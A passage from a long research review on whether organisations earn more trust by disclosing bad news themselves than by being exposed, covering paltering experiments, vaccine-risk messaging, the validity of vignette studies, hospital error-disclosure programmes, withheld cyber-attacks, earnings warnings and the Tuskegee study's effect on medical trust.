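A company can also play down a danger without saying anything false. If a journalist asks a drug company whether its new pill causes seizures, the company might reply that thousands of patients have taken it safely. That may be true even if 20 other patients had seizures.

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It differs from omission because the speaker is trying to change what the listener believes. The researchers asked 184 executives on a negotiation course how often they paltered. About 52% said they did so in at least some of their negotiations, while 21% said they told outright lies in at least some.

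This survey deserves some caution because one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of data fraud in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data for the paper, three of her four co-authors say that she was involved in collecting the survey data but not the data for the experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems. Half the participants could tell the truth or claim it had never had any. The others could tell the truth or reply that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before.

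Participants earned a $1 bonus if they sold the car. The chance of a sale was 30% with the truth, 60% with the misleading truth and 80% with the lie. Although the lie was more likely to earn the bonus, only 55% of those who could lie did so, compared with 71% of those who could tell the misleading truth. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the ethics of the misleading truth at 4.05 on average and the lie at 2.12.

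Rogers and colleagues found that once people discovered the deception, they judged the ethics of palterers, who mislead with true statements, very similarly to those of liars. Palterers could also suffer similar damage to their reputations. They expected a milder reaction because they focused on the accuracy of their words, while the people they had deceived focused on having been misled.

Having lawyers check every sentence of a reassuring statement may protect a company in court, but customers who learn what the statement left out may still treat it as a lie. People also judged paltering more harshly when it came in reply to a direct question, so a misleading answer to a regulator or a reporter may do more damage than the same words in an advertisement.

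Levine and Schweitzer found in *Prosocial Lies* (2015) that lies intended to help the listener increased trust in the speaker's benevolence but reduced trust in the speaker's integrity. Officials who play down a danger to prevent panic may therefore lose trust in their integrity even if people accept that they meant well. A minister who reassures shoppers about beef may not even be seen as benevolent, because the reassurance also helps farmers and the government.

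### Candour before anything has gone wrong

These experiments all begin with an offence, an accusation or something to hide. An organisation may also have to decide how openly to describe the drawbacks of something it still recommends. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues studied this choice by testing messages about COVID-19 vaccines on more than 13,000 people in Denmark and the United States. Some messages were vague and reassuring, while others disclosed specific features of a vaccine, either positive or negative.

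Disclosing the vaccine's negative features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

An authority therefore has little reason to be vague when it has good news about a vaccine. If the news is bad, it faces a conflict, because openness may reduce uptake immediately, while the benefit to trust matters later, for example when the authority has to recommend another vaccine or ask people to stay at home.

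Admitting uncertainty about a number seems to reduce trust less than many officials fear. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one on the BBC News website. People read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with the uncertainty described only in words.

Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words. A range may reduce trust less because it shows that somebody has measured the uncertainty, whereas a phrase such as "it could be higher or lower" doesn't tell readers how much higher or lower.

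In 2022 John Kerr and colleagues ran two experiments with British participants, the first on COVID-19 vaccines and the second on nuclear power. Each compared a whole message written to persuade with one that gave benefits and risks, explained the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings in advance.

For vaccines, people found the balanced and persuasive messages equally trustworthy and were equally willing to get vaccinated after either one. For nuclear power, they trusted the balanced message more, but the persuasive message left them more supportive. A message can evidently change people's minds even when they have doubts about it, so an organisation that measures only support for its product might choose the less trusted message.

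In both experiments, people who started with negative or neutral views of the subject found the balanced message more trustworthy. This resembles Fennis and Stroebe's finding that confession helped companies with poor records, and surprise may explain both results.

Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks reduced acceptance in Petersen's study but not in Kerr's. One likely reason is that Kerr's balanced message included benefits as well as risks, while Petersen's negative message concentrated on the drawbacks. How much candour reduces acceptance may depend on what else the message contains and how bad the news is.

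Most of these studies did not test how people react once the speaker is proved right or wrong. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues did so in a 2022 online trial with British adults. Participants read a government announcement that either sounded certain about how well a new COVID-19 vaccine worked or admitted uncertainty, and then learned that the vaccine was less effective than hoped. Trust in the government and willingness to get vaccinated fell more among those who had read the confident announcement.

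### Trust in the speaker and acceptance of the product

How much an organisation should value trust over immediate acceptance depends partly on how often it will need people to believe it. Suppose a health agency plans to recommend two vaccines, one after the other. Being open about the first vaccine's side effects would reduce its uptake by 4 percentage points. Hiding them would avoid that loss, but if people found out, uptake of the second vaccine would fall by 20 points.

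If the agency cares equally about both vaccines, candour is better for uptake when the chance of exposure is above 20%. If candour also earns enough trust to raise uptake of the second vaccine by 2 points, the threshold falls to 10%. A company with only one product has no second vaccine to protect, so it has less reason to accept the initial loss. These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments measured both sides of the trade-off over several years.

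Lower acceptance also doesn't always harm the public. Some people who refuse a vaccine after reading about a side effect may have misunderstood a tiny risk. Others may have a medical condition that makes the side effect more dangerous for them, and they are right to hesitate. An experiment that counts refusals without separating these two groups can't show whether the candid message led to worse decisions.

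## How far written-scenario experiments apply to real firms

Most experiments on confession and exposure are vignette experiments, in which people read one of several versions of a short story about an organisation and then rate the organisation. Because the versions differ in only one or two details, researchers can see how much it matters who broke the news. Whether it would matter as much to a real company's customers is a question of external validity. Three teams have tested the external validity of vignette experiments by comparing people's answers with what people actually did. They studied citizenship, hiring and data sharing, so their results apply to companies only by analogy.

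### Comparing answers with behaviour

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and then voted in secret. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used these votes to check survey answers. They described invented applicants to 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and asked them whether they would accept each one.

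In the real referendums, the applicant's country of origin mattered most. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best survey design, which showed two applicants side by side in a table, reproduced this penalty almost exactly. Across 21 effects, its estimates differed from those from the referendums by an average of 2 percentage points.

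The design most like the company experiments did worse. In it, people read a short paragraph about one applicant at a time, much as voters had done with the leaflets, and their answers showed no clear penalty for any country of origin. This was probably because they weren't paying close attention, since 72% accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% of those who saw the side-by-side tables. People who accept everyone aren't responding to the details, so their answers make every effect look smaller.

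A separate sample of students and staff at a university in Zurich gave the least accurate answers. These were up to 28 points away from the real effects, and the group did not penalise Turkish or Yugoslav applicants at all. They may have had different opinions from the voters in those municipalities. Students can be a reasonable sample for a company that sells to students, but they are a poor guide to how pensioners will react to news about a heart drug.

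Even the best design predicted the overall rejection rate poorly. It implied that voters would reject about 21% of the applicants, when they had actually rejected 37%. An experiment about a company could likewise be right about how much a confession helps but badly wrong about how many customers will leave.

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, got a more discouraging result. They preregistered their study, publishing their hypotheses and plan before collecting data. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers who were advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, which 480 completed.

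In the real applications, a Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points, but in the survey it made no difference. The employers may have been hiding their prejudice in the survey, but that wouldn't explain why the results also differed for dropping out of college, a less sensitive detail. Applicants who had dropped out did slightly better than other school-leavers in the real applications (a difference that could be chance) and 5 points worse in the survey. Restricting the analysis to employers who took more time over their answers, or who seemed less concerned about looking good, did not bring the survey results closer to the real ones.

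*Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) compared what people in Hungary said they would do with what they did. The analysis covered 769 people who had rated how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data. When the researchers asked for the data nine months later, 21% gave it. Stated willingness had a correlation of 0.28 with actual donation, so it accounted for only about 8% of the variation in behaviour.

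Forster and Neugebauer argue that vignettes are still suitable for studying attitudes and judgements, which is what researchers first developed them for. If so, trust ratings in company experiments are more believable than answers about whether people would buy from the company, because trust is an attitude, while a purchase is a decision that costs money.

### What a short story leaves out

Someone who has never heard of AescuMed can judge it only by the article in front of them. A patient who has taken a real company's medicines for twenty years can also draw on that experience, so it should matter less to her who broke the news. In *The Role of Prior Expectancies and Relational Satisfaction in Crisis*, Kim (2014) studied a real crisis and found that people's earlier expectations of the organisation, and their satisfaction with their relationship with it, predicted how negatively they responded.

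Experiments with invented companies may make communication look more powerful than it is. *Meta-research on crisis communication* (Elgueta-Ruiz, Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 analysis by Xu comparing social media with traditional media as channels for organisations to communicate. Using social media reduced blame, and the effect was larger for fictitious organisations than for real ones, and larger among students than among other people. The analysis concerned the choice of medium rather than confession, but it suggests that student samples and fictional firms both exaggerate results. For popular brands, however, experiments with invented firms may understate the benefit of disclosure. In *Weathering the crisis*, people who felt attached to a brand responded better to its disclosure, and participants have no such attachment to an invented company.

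Participants also have to read the story, whereas many real customers would see only a headline and never find out whether the company or a journalist spoke first. Even in the experiment with the politician Brian Wallace, readers were rather unsure who had revealed his behaviour. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues asked them to rate from 1 to 9 how true it was that somebody else had revealed it. Those who had read Wallace's own confession averaged 5.35, and those who had read the committee's announcement averaged 6.75. If a confession adds one point of trust among people who notice it, and only a third of customers do, the average gain is a third of a point.

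The written scenarios rarely include critics who respond to the company. After a real confession, a journalist may ask why the company waited so long, or a rival may point out that a lawsuit was about to reveal everything. Mock jurors gave no credit for a confession once the opposing lawyer had called it a tactic, so critics probably reduce the benefit of confessing. But critics can do even more harm to a company that stayed silent, because a newspaper that uncovers a secret often keeps writing about it.

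In one respect, the experiments probably understate the damage exposure does. In the AescuMed story, an outside agency discovered the headaches. A real investigation might also find memos proving that managers had known about them for years. Since lies did lasting damage in the trust game, proof of a cover-up would probably widen the gap in trust between firms that confess and firms that are exposed.

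Participants usually give their ratings within minutes, which could bias the result in either direction. After a month, customers may remember the headaches but forget who announced them, and the benefit of confessing would then fade. In the trust game, however, the gap between the two partners, only one of whom had lied, grew over the later rounds. Researchers could settle this by asking the same participants again some weeks later. The Hungarian study shows that researchers can reach many of the same people after nine months.

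The wording of the company's response matters too. *Crisis response strategy manipulation* (2022) found that researchers have rarely checked whether the responses in their experiments match the theoretical definitions. According to Elgueta-Ruiz and colleagues' summary of the paper's own experiments, an explicit apology worked better than an implicit one, and better still with corrective measures added. Claeys's finding that an apology can make up for a late admission may therefore depend on how she worded the apology.

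Everyone in the experiment finds out about the problem, which is the most misleading feature for an executive who is hiding one. The earlier invented example had trust ratings of 7 for an undiscovered problem, 5 after a confession and 3 after exposure. With a 30% chance of exposure, a company that stayed silent would have an average rating of 5.8, which is 0.8 points higher than if it confessed.

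### How small samples exaggerate effects

In the pooled experiments on politicians and doctors, confession had a reported effect on trustworthiness of *r* = 0.13. An experiment needs about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

To work this out, researchers first convert *r* into *d*, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. With two groups of equal size, *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²), so an *r* of 0.13 gives a *d* of about 0.262. The number of people needed in each group is then

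*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 228

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of passing it.

Many company experiments are much smaller. The AescuMed groups had 34 and 31 students, and Claeys's fraud experiment had about 34 people per version. With 30 people in each group, a result is significant only if the measured *r* is at least 0.25, so any experiment of that size that detects a true effect of 0.13 must overestimate it. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published effects will be too large on average.

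The calculation may be too pessimistic, because 0.13 probably understates the effect. The pooled effect is nearer 0.25 when calculated in the same way as the figures for the company experiments. A study with about 60 people per group could detect an effect of that size. The table shows approximate results for both values.

| People per group | Chance of detecting a true *r* of 0.13 | Average *r* in those significant results | Chance of detecting a true *r* of 0.25 | Average *r* in those significant results |
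|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17% | 0.31 | 50% | 0.34 |
| 50 | 25% | 0.25 | 72% | 0.29 |
| 70 | 34% | 0.22 | 86% | 0.27 |
| 230 | 80% | 0.15 | over 99% | 0.25 |

The AescuMed result of 0.48 is high even for a small experiment that happened to reach significance.

Testing when confession works takes many more people than testing whether it works, because researchers have to compare one difference with another. If confession had an effect of 0.13 for disreputable companies and none for respectable ones, an experiment would need about 460 people in each of four versions, or more than 1,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the contrast. Even if the effect for disreputable companies were 0.25, the experiment would need about 470 people in total. Van Laar's experiment on reputation and those of Fennis and Stroebe were all smaller than that, so it isn't surprising that their findings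 conflict.

It is easier to test whether confession helps on average, because researchers can combine several versions of the story. Alriyami (2020), a doctoral dissertation, divided 940 people among 16 versions, or only about 59 people per version. But if half the versions included a confession, the main comparison had about 470 people on each side, which is plenty to detect even an effect of 0.13. Confession improved satisfaction, credibility, intention to buy and willingness to recommend the company.

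Large samples do not stop researchers from measuring several outcomes and emphasising whichever one worked. Preregistration makes that harder.

### Comparing real cases

Researchers can avoid artificial scenarios by studying real crises, but then they can't control which organisations confess. Zhou and Shin studied six pairs of real cases, each matching an organisation that had announced its own crisis with one that had not. They compared what the organisations said, how messages framed the crisis and what emotions the public expressed.

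The conclusion that confession may work differently across cultures is a good reason not to assume that results from Dutch and Belgian readers hold everywhere, but it is weak evidence about any particular culture because there were so few cases. If three of the pairs came from each type of culture, confession would do better in all three pairs from a given type one time in eight by chance alone. Public emotion is also only loosely related to trust, since people can be angry with a company and still believe its next warning.

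There are more studies of other responses to a crisis, but they are no easier to interpret. Elgueta-Ruiz and colleagues describe a 2017 review by Arendt and colleagues of 110 articles on apologies and image repair. It found that corrective action was the most successful strategy, while denial was the least successful and the most common. But a company can take corrective action only if it can fix the problem, and a company that can do that might have recovered well whatever it said.

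Kim, Avery and Lariscy (2011), in *Reputation Repair at the Expense of Providing Instructing and Adjusting Information*, reviewed 51 articles on crisis responses and recorded whether each article's authors thought the response had been effective. Hindsight can bias such judgements. The review quotes Coombs's complaint that research on repairing reputations had produced "more speculation about what should be done" than tests of the advice. It also found that researchers had focused much more on reputation than on telling people how to protect themselves. A response judged effective in this research may therefore have done little for the people in danger.

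The wider literature is also geographically narrow. Elgueta-Ruiz and colleagues examined 391 articles on crisis communication published in *Public Relations Review* between 2000 and 2023, and about 71% had at least one author at an American institution.

### Which findings to rely on

The main argument for written scenarios is that random assignment isolates a cause, which is almost never possible with real scandals. If companies tend to confess to minor faults and hide serious ones, the public will be angrier with companies that someone else exposes, even if confession itself makes no difference. In an experiment, one group reads that the company confessed and the other that someone else exposed it, but both read about the same fault, so the fault cannot explain why they rate the company differently. Running the same test with real companies would be unethical because it would mean ordering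 them to hide dangers from half their customers.

When people will learn about a problem anyway, they tend to trust an organisation a little more if they hear about it from the organisation first. This conclusion is fairly secure. The effect appears in mock trials, in the pooled experiments on politicians and doctors, and in many of the company experiments, although some well-run comparisons found no effect. It is probably weaker when the organisation is obviously acting in its own interest.

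The size of the effect is much less certain. The exposure thresholds calculated for AescuMed and the computer company rest on small samples and assumed starting points, so they are not reliable forecasts. Claims that confession works best for companies with bad reputations, or for one type of crisis, are too inconsistent to guide decisions.

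## Field comparisons of organisations that disclosed and organisations that were found out

Researchers have compared real organisations that disclosed medical errors or cyber-attacks with others that kept quiet until they were found out. They have also made a related comparison for disappointing profits. The patients and investors in these studies had real money at stake, unlike the readers of an invented news story.

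The main difficulty with these comparisons is that organisations choose what to disclose. Suppose 200 companies suffer cyber-attacks. Half the attacks are mild and lower the company's share price by 1%, and half are severe and lower it by 4%, whoever announces them. The companies disclose 80 of the mild attacks and 20 of the severe ones, and outsiders expose the rest. Shares then fall by an average of 1.6% after a disclosure and 3.4% after an exposure. Disclosure has no effect on the share price in this example, but it appears to save a company 1.8% of its value because of selection bias. If companies mostly disclosed the severe attacks instead, disclosure would appear harmful.

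### Hospitals that tell patients about errors

Until July 2001, the University of Michigan Health System usually passed injured patients' claims to a defence lawyer. It then began to admit fault and offer compensation whenever its own investigation found an error. If it found none, it explained its reasons to the patient and fought the claim. Staff also reported injuries to the programme, so some patients probably heard about errors they would never have discovered themselves.

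Comparing the years before and after this change is more useful to a manager than an experiment on confession and exposure, because the earlier years include both injured patients who found out about errors and others who presumably never did.

Many doctors feared that disclosing errors would be expensive, since patients who would have known nothing could now make a claim. In 2007 David Studdert, Michelle Mello and colleagues built a model that predicted liability costs might rise. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, examined 1,131 claims that the Michigan system received between 1995 and 2007 and found that costs fell after the programme began.

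| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Monthly liability costs per $1,000 of revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |

Claims fell even though the count included those that began when the hospital itself disclosed an error. Almost all the clear improvement came from a drop in lawsuits. Other claims also fell, but that decrease could be due to chance.

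The hospital also paid fewer patients, about 32 a year compared with 53 before. Kachalia and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, such as safer care or patients who wanted only an explanation and an apology. They also acknowledge that the hospital may not have disclosed every error. However, staff became much more willing to report problems internally, with 2,660 incidents reported in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008.

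The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. A 1994 state law had capped some damages and required patients to give six months' notice before suing, and claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The hospital's costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% lower than its actuaries had predicted, but the forecast may have missed changes unrelated to candour. The hospital also combined disclosure with offers of money and a drive to improve safety, so the figures do not isolate the effect of disclosure alone.

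Two Massachusetts hospital systems later adopted a similar programme, and this time researchers had a comparison group. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared trends at four hospitals that adopted the programme with those at similar hospitals that did not. The rate of new claims and the cost of legal defence improved at some of the adopting hospitals. Medical Xpress' *Study finds hospital communication-and-resolution programs do not expand liability risk* (2018) reported that total liability costs and the average payment did not change significantly at any of them.

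The better-controlled study therefore gave a much weaker result than Michigan's 59% fall in costs. It still found no evidence that candour makes hospitals pay more, although four hospitals may be too few to detect a modest increase. Selection could also have influenced the result, because hospitals already improving their safety may be more willing to join such a programme.

*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism About Communication-And-Resolution Programs* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) looked at individual cases in the same hospital systems. Only 5% of the cases led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit, and when the programme paid compensation, the median payment was $75,000. *In patient injury cases, revealing facts, offering apology does not lead to increase in lawsuits* (Duff-Brown, 2017) compares this with a national median of about $225,000 for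 patients who won malpractice lawsuits.

Both figures are less reassuring than they look. Patients who sue and win probably have worse injuries than the average patient in the programme. In about three-quarters of the 989 cases, the hospital concluded that care had met the proper standard, so most of these patients would have had a weak claim anyway. But 60 of the cases entered the programme because the patient had already given notice of a lawsuit, which makes the 5% figure more impressive.

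Other studies mostly found similar results. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors*, a 2024 review, covered five studies of such programmes, most of which found fewer claims and lower costs. The results were different in Pennsylvania, where a 2002 law aimed to make hospitals disclose more errors. According to research summarised in *Breaking the Silence*, a 2025 paper on nurses in Saudi Arabia, claims that followed a disclosure settled for much more than other claims, and the number of claims per 1,000 admissions did not change. However, the largest settlements were for severe injuries. If hospitals were more likely to disclose severe errors, the higher payments may be due mainly to the injuries rather than to disclosure.

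In *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (2025), Hickson, Boothman and colleagues argue that saving money on claims is not the purpose of these programmes. They think open investigations are more likely than traditional ones to uncover dangers to patients. If they are right, claims may have fallen partly because hospitals injured fewer people.

None of these results measures trust directly. A patient who accepts $75,000 and drops the matter may never want to see the surgeon again.

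### Cyber-attacks that companies withheld

In 2018 Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared cyber-attacks that companies disclosed with those that companies withheld but others uncovered. Their data covered 276 attacks on 156 companies listed on American stock markets between 2010 and 2015.

The researchers counted an attack as withheld only if the company clearly knew about it and kept quiet for at least two days before an outsider discovered it. These outsiders included customers whose data had been stolen and the hackers themselves. Companies often admitted later when they had first learned of an attack, so the researchers could check the dates. By this definition, companies withheld 47 attacks and disclosed 143. The researchers put the other 86 in a separate group because, after the attack became known, the company called it immaterial or did not respond.

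The share-price figures below are abnormal returns. The damage figures come from the companies' own estimates, which were available for only 32 of these attacks.

| | Company disclosed | Company withheld, outsiders discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Share price, three trading days later | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Share price, 30 trading days later | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Severity of the attack, from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
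| Damage as a share of the company's value | 0.62% | 1.81% |

After 30 trading days, share prices had fallen about five times as much at companies exposed by outsiders as at companies that disclosed an attack themselves. An earlier version of the study, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber Attacks?* by Amir and Levi, put the loss at about 2.6% when companies withheld an attack, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

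The last two rows show the selection problem. The withheld attacks were somewhat more severe and, by the companies' own estimates, about three times as costly. Neither difference was significant at the 5% level, but both fit Dye's prediction that managers hide the worst news.

The researchers tried to separate the penalty for hiding an attack from the harm the attack itself did. Damage estimates were available for 38 attacks, including some of the immaterial ones. Among these 38, withholding was associated with an extra fall of about 2.3% in the first few days, though the evidence was fairly weak (*p* = 0.08).

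They also looked for something that would push companies to disclose without making attacks worse. Some American states require companies to report certain breaches to the state's attorney general. Companies incorporated in those states withheld about 12% of attacks, compared with 19% elsewhere. When the researchers used only this difference to estimate the effect of withholding, they found no penalty.

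That test is too weak to settle the matter. Taken literally, its estimate for the first few days implies that withholding news of an attack raises a company's share price by about 20%, which is not credible. The researchers warn against reading much into the size of the estimate. State breach laws also generally protect a state's residents wherever the company is incorporated, so the place of incorporation may be a poor guide to what it has to report.

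The earlier rule for when to disclose depends heavily on selection. If the whole gap after 30 days came from who broke the news, and delay did not matter, a company should disclose when the chance of exposure is above 0.72/3.56, or about 20%. But if the withheld attacks were 2.9 times as damaging, disclosing one of them might have cost about 2.1%, which would raise the threshold to about 59%.

Amir, Levi and Livne calculated a different threshold, namely how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose an attack. In Dye's model, investors mark down a silent company by the average withheld loss multiplied by the probability that the company is hiding one. Managers disclose any loss smaller than this markdown. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the markdown, their average of 0.72% implies a markdown of 1.44%. Dividing that by the average withheld loss of 3.56% gives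 a probability of 40%.

On this estimate, managers disclosed an attack only if investors already saw at least a 40% chance that managers were hiding one. The figure depends heavily on the method, and is 69% when calculated from the companies' damage estimates instead of share prices.

Other details suggest that managers weighed how likely they were to be found out. Companies that withheld attacks had about 10 financial analysts following them on average, compared with 14 for companies that disclosed. In a follow-up study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies withheld an attack. Managers were less likely to trade on the news when state law clearly required them to report the attack.

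In 20 cases, the company waited at least two weeks before announcing the attack itself, and its shares did no worse over the following month than those of companies that announced sooner. When outsiders discovered the attack, shares fell by 4.83% if the company had known about it for more than two weeks, and by 1.30% if it had known for less time. These groups are small, but they suggest that investors mind a delay mainly when someone outside the company discovers the attack.

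The comparison also leaves out every attack that stayed secret. American businesses suffered more than 20,000 known breaches in this period, according to the security reports that the researchers used, while listed companies disclosed about 300. The gap suggests that companies that keep quiet about a breach often avoid being found out, but it can't be used to calculate a listed company's chance of exposure, because many of the victims were private companies with no shareholders to inform.

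### Warnings about disappointing profits

A listed company cannot hide poor profits for long, because it has to publish its results. Its managers can only decide whether to warn investors a few weeks earlier.

Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad-News*, studied 93 companies on NASDAQ, an American stock exchange, from 1981 to 1990. Managers volunteered news about earnings about once for every ten quarterly announcements. They tended to give good news as a figure or range for the year's earnings per share, and usually gave bad news as a statement about the current quarter without a number. According to Billings, 25% of companies with very bad earnings news warned investors, while 6% of those with very good news announced it early.

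Skinner's explanation was fear of lawsuits. When a share price suddenly drops, people who recently bought shares may sue the managers for hiding what they knew. An early warning makes the final surprise smaller and the accusation harder to prove. Managers who fear lawsuits therefore have a reason to be candid even if they don't care about trust.

It is less clear whether warnings prevent lawsuits. Skinner's later study, *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (1997), found that companies had disclosed early more often in the quarters that led to lawsuits. He attributed this to selection, because managers are more likely to warn when the news is worse, and worse news also attracts lawsuits. Billings describes the evidence as mixed, with some research finding that warnings don't trigger lawsuits and may deter certain kinds. *Releasing bad earnings news early could deter lawsuits*, in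 the Spokane Journal of Business, reports a study by the accounting researcher Mergenthaler, who found that the earlier companies announced bad news, the less likely they were to be sued.

Managers may not believe such findings. *Does litigation change managers' beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?* (Billings, 2021) cites earlier research showing that managers disclose less after a lawsuit over their earnings disclosures, perhaps because they conclude that even honest disclosures cause trouble.

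*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Kasznik and Lev, 1995) examined companies whose earnings were about to surprise investors by a large amount. Half said nothing beforehand, and fewer than 10% published a numerical forecast. Warning of bad news seems to have hurt the companies that did it. *Earnings Guidance and Beating Analysts Forecasts* (Rees and Twedt, 2010) reports that their share prices fell significantly more in total than those of similar companies that had not warned.

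But the two groups had different news. Kasznik and Lev found that managers were more likely to warn about lasting problems than about temporary disappointments. A company that has lost its biggest customer for good should lose more value than one whose shipment arrived a week late, even if both report the same earnings.

Tucker (2007), in *Is Openness Penalized?*, tried to correct for this with a method developed by the economist James Heckman, which first estimates how likely each company was to warn, given what outsiders could see. If a company warned despite a low estimate, its managers probably knew of further bad news that the earnings figures did not include. Tucker found that companies that warned had more of this other bad news on average, and the apparent penalty for openness disappeared once she allowed for it.

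*Earnings warnings*, a 2003 dissertation from Texas, also corrected for selection but reached the opposite conclusion, that the penalty for warning of bad news remained. The disagreement is hard to resolve because these corrections rest on assumptions about why managers warn, which nobody can fully check. Warnings could have no effect on share prices or lower them modestly, but neither study suggests that they raise them.

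The content of a warning may also matter. IR Impact's *IR papers* (2010) describes research by Han Donker and Matthew Church on profit warnings from 149 companies listed in Amsterdam. Companies that gave more information had better share returns, especially if they had issued several warnings in a row. This resembles the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that detailed confessions work better than vague ones. Selection could also explain the result, because a company that understands its problem can describe it in more detail and may be closer to solving it.

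### Agreement with the experiments

The cyber-attack study is the closest match to the experiments, since it compares companies that disclosed attacks themselves with companies that outsiders exposed, and its result is in the same direction. The gap in share prices over the first few days corresponds to an *r* of roughly 0.15, estimated from its *p*-value and the number of attacks. That is about the same as the average for the six ratings in the experiments by Fennis and Stroebe and by Claeys. The similarity may be a coincidence, because share prices are not trust ratings and part of the gap exists because the withheld attacks were more severe.

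The hospital results also favour candour and, unlike the experiments, they include some patients who would otherwise never have known about the error. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. Lawsuits fell by 65% in Michigan, while the controlled comparison in Massachusetts found improvements only in some outcomes at some hospitals. These hospitals also offered to pay for their mistakes, whereas most companies in the experiments offered their customers nothing.

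Research on earnings warnings does not show that companies benefit from warning investors before they announce poor results. This does not directly contradict evidence that disclosure helps in other settings, because a company that gives no warning still announces its own results a few weeks later, without being exposed by anyone else.

Selection also seems to bias the two stock-market comparisons in opposite directions. Companies volunteered milder cyber-attacks, but they were more likely to warn investors about worse earnings. The chance of discovery probably explains the difference. A serious cyber-attack may never become public, so companies have most to gain from hiding the worst ones. Poor earnings will come out whatever managers do, and a large surprise invites lawsuits, so managers have most reason to warn when the news is worst. Simple comparisons are therefore likely to make disclosure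 look better than it is when secrets are easy to keep, and worse than it is when they will soon come out anyway.

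## Trust in medicine after secret harm was exposed

Three studies of medical scandals largely avoid the selection bias that arises from comparing organisations that chose what to disclose, because in each case someone else exposed the institution. Economists then compared changes in the use of medicine between people who had more reason to take the news personally and people who had less. They call this a natural experiment because real events, rather than random assignment by a researcher, sorted people into the groups.

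The studies also cover the years before outsiders knew about the harm, so researchers can measure how much damage exposure does compared with successfully keeping the secret. Most experiments on confession don't allow this comparison.

### The Tuskegee syphilis study

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe the disease without treating it, although an effective treatment became available during that time. Contrary to common belief, White (2020) points out in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, some of the men did receive penicillin, and black-run institutions in Tuskegee helped coordinate the research. The study was known within medicine because its researchers published results in journals while it was running, but most of the public learned of it only from press reports in 1972.

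Alsan and Wanamaker (2018), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, examined whether the 1972 news of the Tuskegee study drove older black men away from doctors. They used a triple-difference design, comparing older black men with other demographic groups, before and after the news, at varying distances from the study's victims.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the share of older black men who see a doctor each year falls by 12 percentage points near Tuskegee and by 4 points far away, a difference of 8. Among older white men, it falls by 3 points near Tuskegee and 1 point far away, a difference of 2. Something other than the scandal seems to have reduced visits near Tuskegee by those 2 points, so subtracting them from 8 gives an estimated drop of 6 points among black men due to the scandal.

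Alsan and Wanamaker found that the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee syphilis study was correlated with more mistrust of medicine, fewer contacts with doctors in and out of hospital, and more deaths among older black men. They estimated that the disclosure reduced black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, which would be about 35% of the 1980 gap between black and white men and 25% of the gap between black men and women.

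Alsan and Wanamaker's explanation is that people used the news to predict how doctors would treat them. A man who shared the victims' race, sex and region had the most reason to think it applied to him. In the formal model, a person's own experience of doctors also matters, which may be why the effect appeared only in men. Women have more contact with doctors, particularly through childbirth, and may already have had more reason to trust them.

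A loss of 1.5 years is very large for a news story to cause. If one man in five changed his behaviour, those men would have had to lose an average of 7.5 years of life each. This is not impossible, because untreated high blood pressure or diabetes can shorten a life by years, but many men would have had to avoid doctors for a long time.

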